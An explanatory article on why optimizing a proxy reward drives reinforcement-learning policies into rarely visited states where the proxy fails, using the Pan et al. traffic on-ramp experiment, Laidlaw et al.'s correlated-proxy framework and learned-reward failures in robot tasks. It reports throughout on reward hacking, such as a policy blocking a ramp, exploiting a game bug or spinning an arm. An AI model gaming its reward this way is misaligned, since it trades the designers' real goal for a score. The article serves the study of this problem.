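# Why optimizing a proxy reward leads to unfamiliar states where the proxy fails

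## Proxy rewards and the states a policy visits

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score for what it did, and changes its behaviour to increase later scores. Because the score can rarely measure exactly what the designer wants, designers usually train on a proxy reward, a measurable score that has correlated with the goal in past behaviour.

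A proxy reward can agree with the goal in all of the designer's data and still lead to a bad outcome once training maximizes it. In ordinary traffic, for example, a high average speed means short journeys. But *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a simulated car that learned to stop on a motorway on-ramp and stay there, never finishing its own journey, because this raised the average speed of the traffic.

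A proxy reward agrees with the true goal in the situations that ordinary behaviour produces. Strong optimization changes the policy's behaviour so that it more often reaches situations where the proxy is high. Some of these situations hardly ever occurred before, and nothing ensures that the proxy matches the goal in them. The true outcome can therefore end up worse than it was before training began.

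### States, actions and rewards

A *state* describes the situation at one moment. For a car near an on-ramp, it might contain the positions and speeds of that car and the cars just ahead and behind, which is what the controller observes in the simulation by Pan and colleagues. An *action* is what the controller can do in that state. In this simulation, it sets the car's acceleration. A *policy*, written π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Human driving is also a policy, at least approximately. The other cars in the simulator follow a standard formula for it, in which drivers go as fast as they can but tend to slow down when they get too close to the car in front.

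The probability of each possible next state depends on the current state and the action taken. This setup is called a Markov decision process. The controller therefore influences the states it meets only indirectly. It sets one car's acceleration, but the next state also depends on the other drivers and the laws of motion.

A *reward* function gives a number R(s,a) for each pair of state and action, for instance the average speed of all cars at that moment. A policy earns a long stream of such numbers, and the *discounted return* condenses the stream into one. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the return of a policy π under a reward R as

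J(π,R) = (1 − γ) E[R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …]

where E averages over the chance in the policy and in the traffic. The factor (1 − γ) only fixes the scale: a policy that earns 5 at every step has a return of 5.

The formula works for any reward R, whether or not it captures what the designer wants. The *true reward* does capture this, but it is usually unavailable during training. The *proxy reward* is a measurable score used in its place. In the traffic simulation of Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward is the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, so shorter journeys score higher, and the proxy is average speed. Every policy has a return under each reward. Researchers can compute both returns in a simulator to measure how much damage a proxy has done, but a designer in the field sees only the proxy return.

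### Return as an average over visited states

The formula above follows a policy through time. For the present question it is more useful to ask where the policy spends its time. The *occupancy measure* μ_π(s,a) is the share of discounted time that policy π spends in state s taking action a:

μ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares sum to 1. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a policy's distributional "footprint".

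Suppose γ = 0.9 and a car waits for two steps at the foot of a ramp, then drives at 20 metres per second forever. Waiting has a share of 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, and driving has the remaining 0.81. If the reward is the car's own speed, the average weighted by these shares is 0.19 × 0 + 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. Adding up the rewards over time gives the same number: 0.1 × 20 × (0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 16.2. A car that never leaves the foot of the ramp has a share of 1 for waiting and a return of 0. Both cars have the same reward function, so their returns differ only because their shares differ.

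The two calculations agree for every policy and every reward. The expected reward at step t is a sum over all state-action pairs, each pair's R(s,a) times the probability of being in that pair at step t. Insert this into the return, collect the terms that belong to the same pair, and the total weight on R(s,a) is exactly μ_π(s,a). Hence

J(π,R) = Σ μ_π(s,a) R(s,a)

with the sum running over all pairs. The return is the average reward over the occupancy measure.

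Describing a policy by its occupancy measure loses little information. *AutoQD* (2025) states that, under standard assumptions, occupancy measures correspond one-to-one with policies that depend only on the current state. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) note the one exception, which is that the occupancy measure doesn't determine what a policy would do in states it never reaches. They also point out that the return is a linear function of the occupancy measure. So training a policy amounts to searching for the distribution of visits with the highest average reward among those the environment permits.

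For a proxy this has an awkward consequence. Put the proxy and the true reward on a common scale, apply the identity to each, and subtract:

J(π,R_proxy) − J(π,R_true) = Σ μ_π(s,a) [R_proxy(s,a) − R_true(s,a)]

The bracket is the proxy's error in one state-action pair. If the reward functions stay fixed, training doesn't change these errors, only the weight on each. An error in a pair that the policy never visits adds nothing to the average, however large it is, but the same error can dominate the average if the policy spends half its time there. A designer who has checked the proxy under one policy has checked the average error with that policy's weights, and the trained policy will have different ones.

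A driving policy's actions alter the traffic, so changing one action affects every state that follows. A car that brakes at the end of a ramp soon has a queue behind it and too little speed to merge. Cars that keep rolling are seldom in this situation. Much of prediction does not have this difficulty. A weather forecast does not alter the weather, so a forecaster can test a better model on the same kind of days as the old one.

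### Ordinary behaviour as the yardstick

If the quality of a proxy depends on the policy being followed, any claim that a proxy is good must name a policy. The *reference policy* is the ordinary behaviour the designer used to judge the proxy, such as human driving in the traffic case or a language model's behaviour before reinforcement learning. Laidlaw and colleagues call this the base policy. They argue that designers who write a reward by hand usually imagine some distribution of behaviour and choose a score that captures the objective under it.

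The *correlation* between a proxy and the true reward is measured over state-action pairs drawn at random from the reference policy's occupancy measure. This is the ordinary statistical correlation, which is 1 if the two rewards rise together along a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. An *r-correlated proxy* is one whose correlation with the true reward is some r above zero. *Reward hacking*, a phrase used more loosely elsewhere, here means optimizing a correlated proxy and ending with less true reward than the reference policy gets.

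An *out-of-distribution* state is a state, or a state-action pair, that the reference policy visits rarely or never. The label is relative to the policy, so driving at 250 kilometres per hour is out-of-distribution for commuters but routine for racing drivers. An out-of-distribution state can also be good. If the reference drivers are mediocre, a perfectly timed merge is out-of-distribution.

Human drivers sometimes stop on a ramp for a few seconds until a gap comes, but they hardly ever stay there. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) compares how often two policies visit a state and take a given action there. It uses the ratio L(s,a) = μ_π(s,a)/μ_ref(s,a), which is the new policy's share of time in a state-action pair divided by the reference policy's share. A ratio of 1 means that the pair is as common as before. Wherever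 the ratio exists, the new policy's return is the reference policy's average of L times the reward R. If the reference policy spends 0.1% of its time in a pair and the trained policy spends 50%, the ratio is 500, and the proxy's error in that pair counts 500 times as heavily as it did when the designer checked the proxy.

The extreme case is a state-action pair that the reference policy never visits. The ratio is then undefined because its denominator is zero. As Liu and colleagues observe, the correlation puts no constraint on the true reward there, so it can be arbitrarily bad. In practice, designers often can't tell whether a pair is visited rarely or never, because their records are finite. A pair with a share of one in a million has about a 90% chance of being missing from a record of 100,000 independently drawn moments.

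### Why designers use proxies at all

Training on the true reward would remove the problem, but designers usually cannot do it. According to Pan and colleagues, designers usually choose a proxy because it is easier to measure or optimize. In one of their examples, a city monitors speeds only on highways because monitoring all its roads would be too expensive, and this pushes congestion onto local streets. In another, a recommender system should serve its users' well-being, but its engineers use clicks and viewing time because they can measure those.

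Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a reward for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic law, among other things. Several of these are hard to measure, and the designer would also have to decide how to weigh them against each other.

Learning the reward from ratings avoids having to write it by hand. People compare or score samples of behaviour, and a program fits a reward function to their judgements. But if the samples come from the reference policy, the fitted reward has the same limits as a hand-written one. It may match the raters' judgements on the kind of behaviour they saw, which is enough to make it a correlated proxy, and still be wrong about other kinds. Karwowski and colleagues therefore treat optimizing a learned reward as a distribution shift in itself.

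In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues studied when a proxy is "unhackable", meaning safe under every possible policy. As Laidlaw and colleagues summarize the result, a proxy is unhackable only when it equals the true reward up to scaling. Any other proxy, however well designed, is safe only under some policies.

### Goodhart's law and its extremal variant

The general idea is older than reinforcement learning and comes from central banking. Around 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, found a stable statistical relation between the amount of money people in Britain held and other quantities such as interest rates. The Bank used this work as one argument for replacing direct controls on credit with interest rate policy, which it did in 1971. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".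 Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the relation for broad money, the Bank's preferred measure, broke down within a couple of years, while the one for narrow money held. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the relation almost always failed worst for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a footnote written for a 1975 conference in Australia, Goodhart joked that a statistical regularity will collapse once a government relies on it for control, which became known as Goodhart's law.

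Goodhart attributes the British case largely to the banks. Once they were free to compete, they offered much better interest on deposits, and the old relation between money and interest rates no longer described what people did. This mechanism is quite different from the one in the example of a car on a ramp, and "Goodhart's law" now refers to several mechanisms. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. The relevant one here is the *extremal* variant, in which selection for a high score pushes the distribution of states into a region where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds.

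One model of optimizing a proxy assigns each state s a goal value G(s) and a metric value M(s). A regulator admits only states whose metric reaches some threshold, and raising the threshold represents optimizing harder. In reinforcement learning, the true reward corresponds to G and the proxy reward to M, and training changes the occupancy measure instead of a threshold.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways the relationship between proxy and goal can fail. The first is an insufficient model, where the designer's rule was a simplification that was accurate enough over the observed range. For example, suppose the goal is really G = M − 0.01M² and all observations lie between M = 0 and M = 10. Over that range the second term never exceeds 1, and "more M is better" looks like a general rule. It remains true up to M = 50, where G is 25, but G falls back to 0 at M = 100 and to −75 at M = 150.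 The second is a change of regime, where even a perfectly learned rule stops applying past some boundary, as the relation between height and wind speed changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere. The on-ramp example fits this second description better. While cars are merging, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, but once a car stops for good, its passengers' journey time grows without limit and the average speed barely reflects it.

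Plain noise in the metric, the *regressional* variant, is usually milder than the extremal one. If the metric M equals the goal G plus a random error, then picking states with high M still picks states with higher G on average, though not as high as M suggested. How mild the effect is depends on the distribution of the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that long-tailed discrepancies, where very large errors are not very rare, favour the case in which over-optimizing harms the goal rather than merely failing to help it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) likens the regressional variant to interpolation and the extremal variant to extrapolation, and regards the extremal one as harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

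Optimizing a proxy does not always lead to this failure. Karwowski and colleagues generated many small artificial environments, paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them, and increased the optimization step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Such a fall does not always count as reward hacking, because the policy may still finish with a higher true reward than it started with. In the other experiments, the true reward did not fall this way even when the proxy was optimized as hard as the method allowed.

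## The on-ramp experiment: higher average speed, endless waiting

The car that stopped on the ramp comes from Flow, a program for training automated drivers in simulated traffic. *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic* (Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2018) provides standard Flow tasks for comparing training methods, in which automated cars share the road with human drivers. Pan and colleagues used Flow to study bad rewards. In one of their road layouts, cars from an on-ramp try to merge onto a straight motorway. The standard human-driver formula controls most of the cars, and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning sets the acceleration of the rest.

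The designer wants short journeys without harsh acceleration. Liu and colleagues, who later trained on the same task, describe a proxy reward that combines speed, acceleration and headway (the gap to the car in front), with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward differs only in using commute time instead of speed. Substituting speed for commute time looks harmless, since either long journeys or low speeds could define congestion.

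Pan and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on the proxy and scored each on both rewards. With the smaller networks, the automated cars merge and slightly slow the other cars. The larger networks stop the automated cars on the ramp and keep them there. Motorway drivers no longer have to make room for them, so the average speed rises.

The change from one behaviour to the other happens abruptly at a certain network size, where the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. A designer who could see only the proxy would mistake the jump for an improvement.

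It isn't clear why network size matters here. Even a tiny network could represent standing still, so size more likely affects whether the network learns during training that stopping raises the proxy reward. The abruptness of the change is easier to explain, because behaviour between merging and stopping scores badly on the proxy. A car that creeps onto the motorway is slow itself and also makes other drivers brake.

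### Why a blocked ramp raises the average

Suppose there are 49 cars on a 2.7-kilometre stretch of motorway and one on the ramp, and that a new car reaches the ramp whenever one has merged. The motorway cars drive at 30 metres per second if nothing disturbs them and at 27 if they have to let others in. The ramp car averages 17. While cars are merging, the average speed of all 50 is

(49 × 27 + 17) / 50 = 26.8

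If the ramp car stops for good, it becomes

(49 × 30 + 0) / 50 = 29.4

The stopped car loses 17 metres per second, but the other 49 gain 3 each, or 147 in total. In general, if N motorway cars each gain d and the ramp car loses v, stopping raises the average whenever N × d is larger than v. With these speeds, six motorway cars would be enough.

Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the stopped car also blocks the cars behind it. Each blocked car adds another zero to the average speed. With five cars standing on the ramp the average is still 27.2, but with six it is 26.7, slightly less than if everyone had merged. So stopping raises the average only while there are few cars on the ramp compared with the motorway. Pan and colleagues note that this was the case in the simulation.

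Blocking the ramp raises the average speed but increases total journey time. A motorway car needs 100 seconds for the stretch at 27 metres per second and 90 seconds at 30. About 2,000 cars pass in an hour, so together they save roughly 5.6 hours of driving. Suppose that 200 cars an hour arrive at the ramp, most of them queuing on the roads behind it. After one hour, 200 cars have waited half an hour on average, a loss of 100 hours. After two hours, 400 cars have waited an hour on average, and the loss is 400 hours against a saving of about 11. The saving grows in proportion to time and the loss grows with its square, so the loss per journey, even averaged over all the cars, keeps rising for as long as the ramp stays blocked.

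A stationary car contributes zero to the average speed, whether it has stood there for ten seconds or ten hours. In free-flowing traffic, speed still tracks journey time closely. The stretch takes 108 seconds at 25 metres per second and 90 seconds at 30, and the relation between those speeds is almost linear. But at 1 metre per second it takes 45 minutes, and at zero the journey never ends. The proxy's other terms also give the first car in the queue little reason to move, since it isn't accelerating and has open road ahead.

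### Real ramps and short waits

In this example, holding cars on the ramp for up to about three minutes reduces the total time that people spend travelling. After that, the waiting outweighs the time saved on the motorway. Road authorities use ramp meters for this purpose, traffic lights that let cars onto a motorway a few at a time. In the autumn of 2000, Minnesota switched off about 430 of them around Minneapolis and St Paul for several weeks because the state legislature wanted to know whether they worked. According to Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2001), drivers had been waiting an average of 2.3 minutes at metered ramps in peak periods. Without the meters, this wait almost disappeared, but driving the test stretches of about nine miles took 2.5 minutes longer, an increase of 22%. Peak-period crashes rose by 26% after seasonal adjustment.

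Once the evaluators counted the waits on the ramps, they estimated that the meters saved only about 25,000 hours of ordinary travel time a year across the whole region, compared with 2.6 million hours of unexpected delay avoided. *Ramp Meters on Trial*, a separate analysis of two of the motorways, found that metering on one of them helped trips of more than three exits and hurt shorter ones. It also found that metering may not shorten whole trips if the wait on the ramp is included. In the surveys by Cambridge Systematics, about 80% of respondents favoured metering in some form, but after the shut-off they were also more inclined to think that the waits had been too long.

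Holding a car on a ramp is therefore ordinary and sometimes useful. A traffic engineer might well have approved if the trained policy had held each car for a minute, but in the simulation it caused harm by never letting the cars go.

### Nine proxies in four simulators

The ramp is one of nine cases in the study by Pan and colleagues, which also uses three other simulators. One models an epidemic with data from Austin, Texas, and the policy tightens or loosens social distancing rules each day. Another models a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the policy decides how much insulin to give. The last is Riverraid, an Atari game in which a plane flies over a river and shoots at enemies. Some of the proxies give the right quantities the wrong weights, others measure a different quantity, and one measures the right quantity over too small an area.

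| Simulator | True objective | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Acceleration penalized too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Lane changes penalized too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
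| Epidemic | Low economic, health and political cost | Health cost penalized too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points with smooth movement | Smoothness given too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Reward for surviving without shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Low cost of treatment | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

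The true reward fell in five cases, and in four of them it fell suddenly. The fall in the epidemic case is less clearly bad than the blocked ramp. There, the larger networks impose restrictions earlier than the smaller ones, which keeps both the use of intensive care and the average level of restrictions low. Many people would call that good policy. The larger networks do worse on the true reward because it also includes a political penalty for imposing rules before the public sees signs of infection. How bad the outcome is depends on how much weight that penalty deserves.

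The diabetes case is even more open to dispute, because a simulator can show that two rewards diverge, but somebody has to decide which one is the true reward. The larger networks reduce the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but use more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one avoided visit pays for about 4,200 units. By their calculation, the extra insulin still costs more than the avoided visits save, which is a loss for a patient who must keep costs down. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator but treat health as the true reward and cost as the proxy.

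In the other four cases the larger networks did no such damage, although the proxies were designed to be wrong. The clearest example is the Riverraid proxy that rewards the plane for staying alive and shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steer better, so their planes survive longer and pass more checkpoints, which earn points in the game. The proxy and the true reward therefore rise together. Even so, some of the trained policies exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the clock runs on. They earned a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting, even though the plane went nowhere, much like the car on the ramp.

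### Other ways to optimize harder

Network size is an imperfect measure of how hard a policy optimizes, because a larger network doesn't always learn a better policy. Pan and colleagues define optimization power more broadly as the range of policies that training can effectively search. They varied network size the most, changing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. As a check, they tried three other measures, each in one simulator.

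The first was training time, in Riverraid. With the proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight, the proxy and true rewards improved together at first, but further training lowered the true reward. The table shows no fall in true reward for this same proxy, so whether a proxy looks safe can depend on which kind of optimization the researchers increase.

The traffic experiment varied the precision of the controls by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step size. A smaller step lets the policy adjust a car's speed more finely. As the step shrank, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant but the true reward fell.

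In the epidemic simulation, they gave the policy better information by testing more of the population at random. Again the proxy reward hardly changed, and the true reward fell slightly.

In these last two results, the true reward fell although the proxy reward barely rose, so the policy wasn't simply giving up true reward to gain proxy reward. This may be because many policies score about equally well on the proxy, and finer control or better information changes which of them training finds. That explanation is a guess, because there was only one simulator for each measure. Still, the results mean that a designer can't rely on a suspicious jump in the proxy as a warning.

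### The same ramp, with human driving as the reference

The comparison between small and large networks doesn't establish that average speed was a good proxy to begin with, meaning that it tracked journey times in ordinary traffic. Pan and colleagues measured correlations, but in policies that were already training on the proxy, and in the merging task with speed as the proxy the correlation was negative. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the designer had chosen a bad proxy.

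Laidlaw and colleagues repeated the experiment with a reference policy. They generated driving data from the human-driver formula and trained a network to imitate it, because designers often obtain a reference policy this way in practice. They then recorded the proxy and true rewards for the states and actions the network produced. Higher average speed went with shorter commutes, so speed is a correlated proxy for this kind of driving.

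Next they trained a policy on the proxy alone. It started as a copy of the imitated driver, so at first it drove roughly as a person would. The network had four layers of 512 units and trained for ten million simulated steps, in 250 rounds of 40,000. By the end, the policy was blocking the ramp. It mostly visited states with a high proxy reward and a low true reward, which the imitated driver was very unlikely to reach. The correlation between the two rewards had broken down.

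The table gives the true reward in thousands. For the trained policies, this is the median of five training runs. Values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Imitated human driver | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy | −57.38 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy made the true reward about 25 times as negative as it was for the imitated driver. The driver had left room for improvement, since a policy trained on the true reward (last row) brought that reward more than halfway to zero. That policy also had to move away from human driving to improve, but the loss from training on the proxy was about 40 times as large as the gain from training on the true reward.

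The exact size of the loss means little, because the stopped car's journey time keeps growing as long as the simulation runs. The experiment also doesn't measure how often such failures happen. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted to test ways of preventing reward hacking, so they adjusted the training settings to make the policy optimize the proxy properly and ensure that reward hacking would occur.

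## Why the correlation covers only states that are often visited

In the imitated human driving, higher average speed correlated with shorter commutes, yet a policy trained to maximize speed blocked the ramp. Both can be true because a correlation is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one occurs under the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues first measure, for every state-action pair, how far each reward lies from its mean under the reference policy, in standard deviations σ:

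Z_proxy(s,a) = [R_proxy(s,a) − J(π_ref,R_proxy)] / σ_proxy

Z_true(s,a) = [R_true(s,a) − J(π_ref,R_true)] / σ_true

The mean of a reward is the reference policy's return J, because a return is an average over the occupancy measure. The correlation is the average product of these distances:

r = Σ μ_ref(s,a) Z_proxy(s,a) Z_true(s,a)

A state-action pair raises r if the proxy and true rewards are both above or both below their means, and lowers r if one is above and the other below. The proxy is r-correlated if r is positive, so even an r of 0.05 qualifies. The rewards must also vary under the reference policy, because if it always earned the same reward, σ would be zero and r would be undefined.

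Laidlaw and colleagues call a correlated proxy *hackable* if maximizing it can end in reward hacking:

J(π,R_true) < J(π_ref,R_true) for some π that maximizes J(π,R_proxy)

The condition concerns the policy that maximizes the proxy reward, so a hackable proxy may do no harm if training stops early or never finds that policy.

Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would offer as a proxy. Training on the negative of the true reward also makes things worse, but its correlation with the true reward is −1, and Laidlaw and colleagues see no reason to call the result hacking. Hacking also requires the trained policy to earn less true reward than the reference policy. A language model that gives mediocre answers after training has therefore not necessarily hacked its reward. If it earns less true reward than it did before training, its designer might have done better not to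 train it.

### What a small weight leaves open

The formula for r weights each state-action pair by its share μ_ref(s,a), and the means and standard deviations use the same weights. If a pair's share is zero, r is the same whether the pair's true reward is −1 or −1,000,000.

Liu and colleagues therefore consider the set of all possible true rewards with a given mean, standard deviation, and correlation with the proxy. A designer who knows only these three numbers can't tell which reward in the set is the true one.

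The true reward of a pair that the reference policy does visit is limited, but only loosely. Z_true² averages 1 by construction, and a pair that takes up a share p of the time contributes p·Z_true² to that average. This contribution can be at most 1, so the pair's true reward lies at most 1/√p standard deviations from the mean. The limit is 2 standard deviations for a pair with a share of one quarter, and 1,000 for a pair with a share of one in a million.

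### Three outcomes on a ramp

Suppose a car on a ramp can push in front of the motorway traffic, merge into a gap, or stop for good. The proxy is the average speed of the traffic in kilometres per hour, and the true reward is minus the delay in minutes. The numbers in this example are made up. It fixes the delay from stopping at 12 minutes, although the delay behind a blocked ramp would keep growing.

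| Outcome | Share of moments under the reference | Speed (proxy) | True reward | Contribution to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push in | 49.95% | 60 | −4 | +0.477 |
| Merge into a gap | 49.95% | 80 | −2 | +0.483 |
| Stop for good | 0.1% | 90 | −12 | −0.017 |

Under the reference policy, speed has a mean of 70.02 and a standard deviation of 10.01, and the true reward has a mean of −3.01 and a standard deviation of 1.04. Stopping is 2.0 standard deviations above the mean in speed and 8.7 below it in true reward, which gives a product of about −17. The product for either kind of merging is only about 1, but the two kinds together are 999 times as common as stopping. Stopping therefore barely affects the correlation, even though it is the worst outcome. The products, weighted by frequency, add up to r = 0.94.

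Now let the share of stopping vary, and keep the two kinds of merging equally common. Within merging, speed deviates from its average by 10 and delay by 1 minute, always in agreement, which gives a covariance of 10. Stopping is 20 kilometres per hour faster than the average merge and 9 minutes worse, which works against the proxy with a strength of 20 × 9 = 180. If p is the share of stopping, the correlation comes to

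r = (1 − 18p) / √[(1 + 4p)(1 + 81p)]

| Share of stopping | Correlation r |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.60 |
| 1 in 18 (5.6%) | 0 |
| 50% | −0.72 |

The speeds and delays are the same in every row. Only how often each state is visited differs, and that is enough to turn a nearly perfect proxy into a misleading one. Training on speed would increase the share of stopping, since stopping has the highest speed.

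If the reference drivers never stopped, the correlation would be 1, regardless of how stopping affected journey times. A designer could also measure a correlation of 1 by chance, because a record of 1,000 independently drawn moments has a 37% chance of containing no stops.

The correlation also doesn't show where the two rewards disagree. Suppose speed predicted delay correctly on average in every situation, but with a random error of about 21 seconds each time. The correlation would again be 0.94, but choosing the fastest outcome would do little harm because the errors are small everywhere. In the three-outcome example, almost all the disagreement is in one rare outcome, which has the highest proxy reward. Even if that outcome, stopping, had a share of one in a million and caused a ten-hour delay, the correlation would still be 0.86.

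### Two stricter standards

Correlation is a weak requirement. One stronger requirement is a uniform limit, where the proxy and the true reward differ by at most some constant c in every state-action pair. Laidlaw and colleagues associate this approach with research on robust decision-making, and cite *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021), a paper on planning when the reward is uncertain.

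A uniform limit on the difference between the proxy and true rewards would give a guarantee that holds whichever states the policy visits. If the two rewards differ by at most c in every state-action pair, their averages differ by at most c under every policy. A policy that scores at least as well as the reference policy on the proxy can therefore average at most 2c less true reward than the reference, because each policy's proxy score can be off by at most c.

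Laidlaw and colleagues reject this standard because realistic proxies don't meet it. In many cases they regard as reward hacking, the proxy differs from the true reward by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. The blocked ramp is one of these cases, so no constant is large enough to bound the difference.

Even where a constant c exists, it may be too large to help. In the three-outcome example, a straight line through the two kinds of merging converts speed into minutes, with 10 kilometres per hour worth one minute. The converted proxy is −4 for pushing in, −2 for merging into a gap and −1 for stopping. The true reward for stopping is −12, so c has to be 11. The guarantee then only limits the loss to 22 minutes, although even the worst policy, which always stops, loses just 9.

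The other option is to require an unhackable proxy, one that is safe under every policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. Unlike the sense of "hackable" above, this one involves neither a reference policy nor a policy that maximizes the proxy. One such pair is enough to make the reward functions hackable, even if training would never produce either policy.

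Skalse and colleagues chose such a strict test because nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. Speed fails the test in the three-outcome example because it ranks always stopping above always pushing in. But nearly every proxy fails, so the test can't be used to distinguish average speed from a reward chosen at random.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore settle for a definition based on the correlation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), by other researchers, uses this definition to state when a corrected reward is no longer hackable, and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition fits the proxies that people use, but it lacks the protection that a uniform limit would offer outside familiar states.

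### Rewards learned from data

A program can keep adjusting a learned reward until it matches the designer's judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a good match gives a high correlation. If the mean squared error of the learned reward over the reference policy's occupancy measure is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε.

The proof takes three lines. The mean squared error equals σ_true² + σ_proxy² − 2Cov, plus the squared difference between the means, which can't be negative. If this total is at most εσ_true², then

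2Cov ≥ (1 − ε)σ_true² + σ_proxy² ≥ (1 − ε)(σ_true² + σ_proxy²)

The sum of two squares is at least twice the product of the numbers, so the right-hand side is at least 2(1 − ε)σ_true σ_proxy. Dividing by 2σ_true σ_proxy gives r ≥ 1 − ε. (Applying the same inequality one step earlier gives the slightly better bound √(1 − ε).)

The mean squared error weights the pairs by the same shares as the correlation, so it can also miss large errors in rare pairs. A pair with share p and error e adds pe² to the mean squared error. If the mean squared error is εσ_true², e can therefore be as large as σ_true√(ε/p). Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of one minute and ε = 0.01, which guarantees a correlation of at least 0.99. The learned reward can then be wrong by at most 8.5 seconds in a pair that takes up half the time. But it can be wrong by 3.2 minutes in a pair with a share of 0.1%, by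 100 minutes in a pair with a share of one in a million, and by any amount in a pair that never occurs.

The straight line through the two kinds of merging is a simple learned reward of this sort. It gives the correct reward for both kinds of merging but overestimates the reward for stopping by 11 minutes. Its mean squared error under the reference policy is 0.001 × 11² = 0.121, about 11% of the true reward's variance. The result of Laidlaw and colleagues therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.89, and the actual correlation is 0.94.

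More data from the same drivers would not help much. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes this point about language models, whose reward model is usually trained on answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. As training changes the answers, the fitted reward model becomes inconsistent, meaning that it does not converge to the right values for the new answers, however many old answers it learns from. A straight line fitted to all three outcomes shows why. With the reference policy's shares, the best line rises by about one minute of true reward for every 10 kilometres per hour, but when stopping has a share of one half, it falls by 2.7 minutes.

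A reward model's accuracy on held-out data is weak evidence that the model is safe to optimize, because held-out comparisons normally come from the same source as the training comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) argue in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that predicting well on data from that source does not guarantee good behaviour from a policy whose answers were rare or absent in that data.

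### High test accuracy and poor behaviour

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. The experimenters used each task's known true reward to decide which of two recorded runs was better. They then trained a neural network to learn a reward from these preferences alone, modeling the probability of preferring run B to run A as exp(R(B)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))], where R is the total learned reward of a run.

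The recorded runs came from a well-trained policy that took random actions some of the time, and the amount of randomness differed between runs. The network learned from 52,326 comparisons and was tested on 1,770 comparisons between 60 new runs. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and repeated this three times.

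| Task | Test accuracy of the learned reward | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the successful policy did, so poor training can't explain these failures. In feeding, for example, it scored 277 on the learned reward, against 124 for the successful policy, but −27 on the true reward, against 129.

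The feeding robot moved its spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. The network should have learned to reward a small distance between spoon and mouth, but it learned to reward a small *signed* difference between their positions, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The two rules nearly coincide in front of the face, where moving the spoon further back also brings it closer to the mouth, and most recorded runs approached from there. The straight line through the two kinds of merging has the same kind of error, because it fits merging but not stopping.

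In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The learned reward correctly scored a motionless folded arm below one that reached the target. But in the recorded runs, joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the network learned a small bonus for speed. This bonus hardly mattered at the speeds in the data, but the spinning arm moved much faster, and at those speeds the bonus outweighed everything else.

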